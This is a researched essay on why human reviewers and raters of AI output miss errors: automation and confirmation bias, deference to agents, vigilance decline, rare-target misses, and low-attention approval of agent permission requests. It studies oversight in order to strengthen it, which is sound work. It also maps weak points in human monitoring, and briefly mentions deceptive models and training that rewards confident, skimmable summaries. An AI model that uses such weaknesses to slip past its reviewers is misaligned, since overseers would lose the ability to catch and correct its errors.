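In the false-consensus experiments, participants chose between two actions and estimated how many of their peers would choose each. In the supermarket story, those who chose the first option estimated on average that 69% of people would choose it, while those who chose the second estimated 43%. For the traffic ticket, the figures were 72% and 49%. Both groups were estimating the same population, so at least one group must have been wrong in each case.

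The gap does not prove that people reason badly, as Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989. Suppose someone has no idea how popular an option is, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Their own choice is then a sample of one, and Bayes' rule gives the expected share of people who agree with them:

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

People who chose the first option should therefore estimate its share at 67%, and people who chose the second should estimate it at 33%. This 33-point gap is wider than the 26- and 24-point gaps in the replication. Krueger and Clement provided better evidence of an error in 1994, when they reported that people still gave their own answer too much weight after learning how others had answered.

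People who write rating guidelines often have only their own reactions to rely on. A writer who thinks medical advice without a referral to a doctor is obviously unsafe may assume nearly every rater agrees, and leave the rule out. When raters disagree, the writer may blame carelessness, and a developer who then filters out the minority labels will have made one person's opinion the standard.

To check the guidelines before they go into use, the writer predicts how raters will divide on, say, 50 borderline items, and a varied group of raters then labels the items independently. Wherever the prediction is far off, the guidelines need a rule or an example. This is worth doing even if false consensus plays no part in rating work, because it finds unclear instructions whatever the cause.

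### Hiding sources, matching styles and splitting scores

Hiding the source from raters is the easiest defence, and a developer can keep the model's name in a separate file for later analysis. The answers may also need editing, since models sometimes mention the company that built them. Raters who use a model every day may still recognise its style. When reviewers need to know the source, as in a security investigation, they can record a first judgment of the content before learning where it came from.

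The best test for style is a pair of texts that make the same claim in different ways. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of text they rewrite, gave participants a human-written scientific finding and a model's version of the same claim. Participants chose the one that sounded more confident, without knowing that one came from a model. The researchers randomised the order of the items and the side on which each text appeared.

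A developer could adapt this by taking answers with known errors, writing a confident and a cautious version of each, and showing the two versions to different raters. If raters catch 70% of the errors in cautious answers and 60% in confident ones, about 360 judgments of each style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the judgments are independent.

Rewriting every answer in one neutral style before raters check it is more ambitious, and riskier. If a model does the rewriting, it may change a claim by replacing "may be" with "is". When the evidence is uncertain, a hedge is part of the answer's content, and a confident statement of a doubtful claim deserves a lower accuracy score. The rewrite should therefore keep words that express real uncertainty and remove only padding, flattery and decoration. Someone has to check a sample of the rewrites against the originals.

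Asking for separate scores for accuracy and tone lets a developer see when a pleasant answer is wrong and decide openly how much each score should count. But style can still affect the accuracy score. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though they were marking specific errors rather than giving an overall score. Crowdworkers in the same study also marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, as well as irrelevant, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Their poor opinion of an answer's relevance had apparently affected their judgment of its accuracy.

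Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, suggests better pay, careful training, precise definitions and a more diverse group of annotators, but doubts that these will remove the problem. A stronger version of the split would have a different person give each of the two scores. The accuracy rater would check each claim in a list taken from the answer, with any hedges intact, against a reliable source. This is slow, so a developer might reserve it for factual answers where mistakes could do serious harm, and for a random sample of the rest to see how often a quick accuracy score is wrong.

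## Deferring to the AI's answer: automation bias and confirmation bias

Reviewers usually see the AI system's answer before forming their own opinion. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, is broader because the belief can come from anywhere. The two biases can combine when a reviewer trusts the AI, adopts its answer and then looks mainly for evidence that supports it.

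Nobody has tested either bias on reviewers the way the Many Labs projects tested anchoring. The evidence comes from separate experiments on law questions, mammograms, heart sounds, school marks and company reports, most of them run by a single team. These experiments measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single trustworthy effect size. Designers can still learn from them, especially where quite different tasks give the same result.

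### When it makes sense to follow the AI

Suppose a model answers 75% of two-option questions correctly and a reviewer working alone answers 55% correctly, with independent errors. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

P = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r]

where m is the model's accuracy and r is the reviewer's. Here P is 71%, so the reviewer should give way. They should overrule the model only when their own evidence on that question would make them more than 75% sure. Frequent acceptance is therefore no proof of bias. Automation bias is the failure to look for or use evidence, such as an error visible on the page, that should have changed the verdict.

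But a reviewer who always accepts the model's answer catches none of its errors, even though their verdicts are right 75% of the time, which is better than they could manage alone. If those verdicts become training data, they also train the reward model to score the errors as correct. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so a developer needs to measure separately how often reviewers reject wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones.

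People seem to reject correct AI answers quite often. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. When the AI was better than the people, the team typically did worse than the AI. A team that accepted every answer would have matched the AI, so a team that did worse on a decision task must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

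### Questioning a model that was right three times in four

Both mistakes appear in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned the model without consulting any other source, and then estimated the probabilities again. A typical question took about seven minutes.

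Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. The probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and roughly doubled them when it was wrong.

The model was wrong on 192 questions, and participants answered 72 of them correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also missed about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. They therefore failed to correct most of the model's errors, and overriding the model made their answers less accurate on balance.

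Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations to see how participants had succeeded. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 40, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible tactic, but it would fail against a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deception.

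### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that asking people to consider the opposite can reduce confirmation bias, and the arguments were intended to do the same for people checking an AI system.

| | No prepared arguments | Arguments for both answers |
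|---|---|---|
| Increase in log-odds of the model's answer | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments clearly reduced the shift towards the model. They also made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this result came from an exploratory analysis. The planned tests showed no significant gain in overall accuracy.

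The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, and it was worse when people had the arguments. Recchia and colleagues treat this as poorer calibration. They explain that people without the arguments were more confident in the model, which usually improves the score when the model is right 75% of the time. With a less reliable model, the result might reverse. The Brier score also depends on more than calibration, since it improves when people are more confident in correct answers, and the team's other calibration measures showed no difference.

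Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with weak AI judges. Letting the judge see a debate, instead of only the overseen model's own case, did not consistently improve overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the model was wrong but lowered it somewhat when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss, but if there is one, it matters more as models improve. Suppose arguments for both answers raise a reviewer's accuracy from 30% to 45% when the model is wrong and lower it from 85% to 83% when the model is right. Overall accuracy then improves only if the model is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Even below that rate, a developer may still want the method where a missed error is far more harmful than a needless rejection.

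The experiment also offered some participants a £6 bonus, which made no detectable difference. The bonus depended on whether another model could raise its accuracy by ten percentage points by imitating the participant's questioning, and no participant's conversations achieved this. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether paying people for correct verdicts would help.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

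Participants in Study 1 could not check the model's claims against other sources. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave participants internet access, more time and better pay. The 106 British freelancers they recruited each answered 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final probability. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

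The list didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference vanished in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, but the researchers had also changed the instructions. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful, so the experiment was a weak test of good research advice.

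More worryingly, doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been after only reading it, even when the answer was wrong. The bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. In one of the Lojban questions, for example, the model had to choose between two translations of a sentence. A participant could look up one word, see that the model had translated it correctly, and feel that the whole answer was sound.

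Finding that a few of an answer's claims are true should make a reviewer only slightly more confident in the answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and a wrong answer differs from a right one only in having a single false claim. A reviewer who checks three claims at random will miss the false one 70% of the time. If the model is right 75% of the time and all three claims check out, the reviewer should be 81% confident that the answer is right. After 20 minutes of successful checking, the reviewer could easily feel far surer than that.

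Confirmation bias could plausibly explain the result of Study 2, but so could misleading websites. If ordinary websites are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, even an unbiased researcher would have grown more confident in the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed to randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited only ten people to work without AI, and did not assign them at random. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, with a margin of error of roughly nine points. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of those people. Seeing the answers may have moved both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish this.

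Hiding the answer may not be enough if the reviewer can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned with human values is true. That person knows the model's answer in advance, has seen the model do well on other tasks, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. They therefore recommend testing oversight methods on judges who already lean towards the model's answer, which is a harder test than using the neutral judges most debate experiments assume.

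### An earlier success, reanalysed

The results of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more hopeful. People who chatted with an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than the assistant alone or people working without it. Participants credited tactics such as cross-examining the assistant and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. When the original team replicated the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such relationship for questions about a long reading passage. This suggests that much of the success on factual questions came from people following a simple rule of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise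 taking the assistant's.

That rule works well as long as people know things the model does not, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more. The reanalysis can't prove that people used the rule, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But it removes the main reason to think that cross-examination produced the gain.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Ordinary participants may defer because they know little about the subject, but that would not explain deference by radiologists reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

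| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, and experience only partly protected against them. However, the comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap must come from good suggestions raising accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. The same limitation applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had received training in AI and could choose whether to consult a language model, yet those whose model made errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose model made none.

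In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance for half of their participants. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (more than a third were students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the sound also did not match the picture on the screen, which was a further clue that the AI was malfunctioning.

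The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Accepting every AI answer would have left them with no correct answers in the last block, so they did resist it to some extent. But once the AI began to fail, they did worse than physicians working on the same recordings without it. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

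### Does judging first help?

Many designers recommend that reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with physicians who classified recordings. Half of them classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had judged first got 52% right and the others got 65%. With only 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so judging first may not have reduced accuracy. It is unlikely to have improved accuracy much either, since the margin allows a benefit of only about two points in that block.

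The accuracy of the physicians' first, unaided judgments did not fall significantly from block to block, so some physicians must have had the right answer and then abandoned it. Schlicker and colleagues point out that the physicians' confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. Given what they had read about the system, this was reasonable at first. By the formula above, a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should conclude from a single disagreement that the AI is probably correct (P = 86%). Their mistake was continuing to believe the 96% figure after many disagreements.

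Other research favours judging first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which both laypeople and experienced clinicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. A language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Every recommendation in the last block of the heart-sound trial was wrong, so less deference there would have meant higher accuracy. However, the AI's accuracy in that trial collapsed unusually fast, in a fixed order, on one narrow task, and a steadier AI might have produced a different result.

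Asking physicians to judge before they see the AI's answer gives the developer a useful record, even if it doesn't improve the final answer. Suppose unaided physicians are right 80% of the time and make errors independently of the AI. They would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings if it were 90% accurate, and on 44% if it were 60% accurate. Someone who compared first judgments with the AI's recommendations across all 24 physicians would have noticed the change in accuracy by the second block, though hardly any of the physicians had noticed it by then. The developer can then send disagreements to another person who has not seen the AI's answer.

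### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Much expert work involves choices with no single right answer, where errors cannot be counted. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of deference on such choices. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to carry out a realistic statistical analysis. Each had to make four choices about method and then recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

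In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin picked two defensible options for every choice and flipped a coin to decide which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin. On the four questions of method, they took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same rate would result if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the rest independently of it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four questions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

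Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A developer who asks reviewers to explain their verdicts would therefore learn little about whether the AI influenced those verdicts. This fits the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, in which people readily gave reasons for choices they had not made.

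These results don't show that the analysts chose badly. Both options were reasonable, the agent argued honestly, and a busy expert might save their effort for choices where one option is clearly better. Some analysts were probably persuaded on the merits. But a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for with each analyst, whereas a real model tends to favor the same option for everyone. For oversight, this means that a hundred reviewers who consult the same model may provide much less than a hundred independent opinions.

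### The AI label, and people who trust AI too little

In all of these experiments, people might have deferred just as much to advice from a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient.

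Teachers gave more weight to an overly harsh proposed mark from an AI than to an identical one from a colleague. Their own marks were off by an average of 1.58 points when the harsh proposal was labelled as an AI's and 1.38 when it was labelled as a colleague's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, though the margin of error was wide enough to hide an effect of similar size.

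The AI label mattered less than the 22% suggests, adding only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The proposed mark was three points too low, and teachers ended up well over a point from the fair mark even when a colleague had supposedly proposed it. Some of that is probably ordinary anchoring on a number. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less able than the colleague in both situations. They also asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks.

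There is also good evidence that people sometimes use AI advice too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people adjusted their judgments towards AI predictions less than they should have, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Yet the same people made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. These results are compatible, because a person who sees a prediction with 95% confidence may stop investigating and still settle on 80%, losing some of the benefit of both the AI's knowledge and their own.

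The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors, too, often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and attributes this partly to confirmation bias. A doctor who has already formed a view may accept AI mistakes that fit it and reject corrections that don't. Confirmation bias can therefore work for or against the AI, depending on whose opinion came first. One risk of having reviewers judge first is that they may defend a wrong answer once they have committed to it.

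Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would therefore be a poor general remedy. It might help reviewers who accept too many of its answers, but it would make others reject more correct ones.

### The cost of saying no

In most review systems, it takes one click to accept an answer and some work to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work matters in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people check supposed AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports, a task with a clear right answer. Some participants, chosen at random, only had to flag a wrong figure, while the others also had to supply the correct one. Those who had to supply a correction engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions.

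This result is useful to designers because the experiment was large and randomized, and its task closely resembles real data labelling. It also suggests that part of what looks like misplaced trust in AI is a wish to avoid extra work. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Goulas and colleagues similarly found that the AI label clearly affected teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, but had little effect on the rest. They warn, however, that these differences between groups are uncertain. The attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have done better because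 they were more careful in general. A developer could include a mix of attitudes on a review team, as Beck and colleagues recommend, but making enthusiasts sceptical might not make them as accurate as the sceptics.

### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Among other things, they must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

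That duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed it. The new deadline is December 2, 2027 for those high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as many medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it does not generally govern the people who rate answers to train a chatbot.

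Awareness is a modest requirement, and the experiments give little reason to think it is enough. Recchia and colleagues' participants all knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but they still became more confident in its errors. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may still have helped somewhat. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

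### Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

The surest way to keep the AI's answer from influencing a reviewer's verdict is to hide it. This is practical when the reviewer can do the task unaided, such as reading a figure from a table or classifying a heart sound. Doing the task takes longer than checking an answer, so a developer might hide the answer only for a random sample. With a sample of 500 out of 10,000 items, the developer can estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often people and the AI disagree. If reviewers who see the AI's answer disagree with it much less often on similar items, the answer is changing their verdicts, and someone should check whether it improves them.

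A reviewer judging an AI's text or plan has to see it, but doesn't necessarily need to see the AI's opinion of it. The review form can leave out the model's stated confidence, its explanation and any note that another system has approved the answer, at least until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The same precaution makes sense for AI judges, because several studies cited by Recchia and colleagues report confirmation bias in language models. A developer can ask a judge for its own solution in a fresh request before showing it the answer under review.

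Accepting and rejecting should also take about the same effort. Following Beck and colleagues, a developer could let reviewers flag an error with one click and have someone else supply the correction. Asking for a short reason with every verdict would also remove the imbalance, but it would slow down the many correct acceptances.

Showing reviewers arguments for both answers is worth a trial where errors are fairly common or very serious, and where the reviewer is likely to have less relevant knowledge than the model. Agarwal and colleagues' work also suggests deciding item by item whether to involve a person. Their method lets the AI decide some cases alone and shows people its prediction only in selected others. That may suit fact-checking, where the developer can measure the AI's accuracy against known answers. It is riskier when the review is meant to establish whether the AI can be trusted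 to decide alone.

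## Missing rare errors: attention, low error rates and routine approval

Even a reviewer who does not trust the AI too much can miss a bad answer or action, because the work goes on for a long time and nearly everything in it is fine. Research on attention points to two separate causes. In the vigilance decrement, people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. In the low-prevalence effect, even rested people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

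### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators spotted fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory in 1948 by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection rate fell after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

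*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. However, most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with flashes, tones or digits, and the largest study of real work did not find the effect. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 specialists read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The specialists detected cancers at the same rate when they had just started as when they had read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which takes most specialists about two hours. The share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th. In one arm of the study, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases late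 in the queue can't explain it.

These specialists set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Mackworth's observers could do neither, and they couldn't look again at a jump they had missed. The result may therefore not hold for reviewers who can't stop when they feel tired. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work, with mixed results. The wartime report showed a clear decline. A later study of 16 radar operators showed none, and baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. Norwegian radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms over their first 100 cases.

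### Rare targets

The evidence on rare targets is more consistent. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of search images containing a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7% (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

Experts miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, so only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12%. The share of cancers was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew the second reading was a laboratory test. But one would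 expect them to take more care over apparently real patients, which makes the 30% harder to attribute to anything but the rarity of cancer. Airport screeners also spotted more weapons when weapons were common, and the improvement carried over when weapons became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

One kind of target can be very rare even when targets in general are not. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI agent can do harm in many ways, and a reviewer may never have seen most of them.

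Some of these misses are motor errors. After hundreds of "nothing here" responses, people press the key too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which the effect disappeared once people could correct their last response. But the same option did not help in harder searches.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss, low sensitivity and a high decision threshold. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless items, and an equally wide curve with a higher mean for bad items. The distance between the means is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ (a different measure from Cohen's d). The decision threshold, t, is how suspicious an item has to seem before the reviewer objects. The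 reviewer catches a share Φ(d′ − t) of the bad items and wrongly objects to a share Φ(−t) of the harmless ones.

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad. A neutral threshold lies at 1, halfway between the averages for good and bad items.

| Threshold | Bad items caught | Bad items missed | False alarms | Share of items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (neutral) | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 83% |
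| 2.0 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 97% |
| 3.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 99.9% |

At the neutral threshold, only about one objection in 20 is justified. Raising the threshold to 3.3 reduces the total number of errors from 1,587 to 95, the lowest this reviewer can achieve. A higher threshold is therefore a sensible response to rarity if every error costs the same. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, and p is the share of bad items, the best threshold is

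t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)]

With 99 harmless items for each bad one, the neutral threshold is best when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (k = 99). A threshold of 1 catches 34 more bad items than a threshold of 2 but raises 1,346 more false alarms, so it is the better of the two when a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easily true of some agent actions. If a needless rejection wastes a minute and a deleted database loses a working week, k is about 2,400. The best threshold is then so low that the reviewer would reject 72% of harmless requests. Nobody would work that way for long, so changing the threshold is not enough when misses are this bad.

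*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People had a higher threshold when targets were rare (Hedges' g = 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Hedges' g is measured in units of the spread between people, so it isn't comparable to the thresholds in the table. A g of 1.80 means that a random person searching for rare targets would have a higher threshold than one searching for common targets about 90% of the time. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. No multi-site replication has tested the effect on one agreed protocol, but the estimate is large enough that it could fall considerably and still indicate an effect.

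Sensitivity may also fall in some tasks. In Evans and colleagues' study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply that the threshold was about 0.2 higher in the clinic and that sensitivity (d′) was 1.4 there, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory.

The threshold rose more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If nearly every item is harmless, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments without feedback found no shift. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can instead lower the threshold, so that they count milder cases as targets. Raters who label harmful prompts seldom receive feedback on each one, so they might become stricter about borderline prompts as clearly harmful ones become less common.

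Vigilance researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether a long watch raises the threshold or lowers sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop looking some of the time. If the reviewer with a neutral threshold read only half the items and approved the rest unread, that reviewer would catch 42 bad items and raise 785 false alarms. The sensitivity calculated from those totals would be 1.2 and the threshold would be 0.8 above neutral, although neither had changed on the items the reviewer read.

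### Approving an agent's actions

As the first section mentioned, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. The reviewer with a threshold of 2 also approves 97% of items and catches half of the bad ones. Someone who rejected the same number at random would catch about three. If 3% of the items were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these reviewers, because it doesn't show which requests deserved rejection.

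Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If testers rejected harmless requests about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests in general, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8. Because the command was plainly dangerous, this suggests that many testers did not read it.

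Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

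Users were less passive about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval, though they may have rejected some because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger. Frequent requests also lead people to avoid them altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

Reading carefully may still not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. In the terms above, they had low sensitivity, and more effort of the same kind would not have raised it.

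In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that agents produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone can follow, and that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and training will produce more of them.

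This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The evidence it cites for loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and studies of tasks such as writing essays with a language model. A more relevant study found that experienced developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. That shows how people take shortcuts, but not that months of approving requests made them worse at judging them. The feedback loop is plausible for the same reasons as other biases in preference data, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show it happening. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, so there is little evidence from real use to settle the matter.

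### Seeded errors

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect in 2007, including making people respond more slowly. Only one raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

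Seeding known errors among real items spreads the same treatment through the queue. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener who spots it that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 seeded displays, each followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two different targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant change in false alarms.

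Seeding only one of two targets did not improve detection of the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often. A developer who seeds only file deletions should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing leaked passwords.

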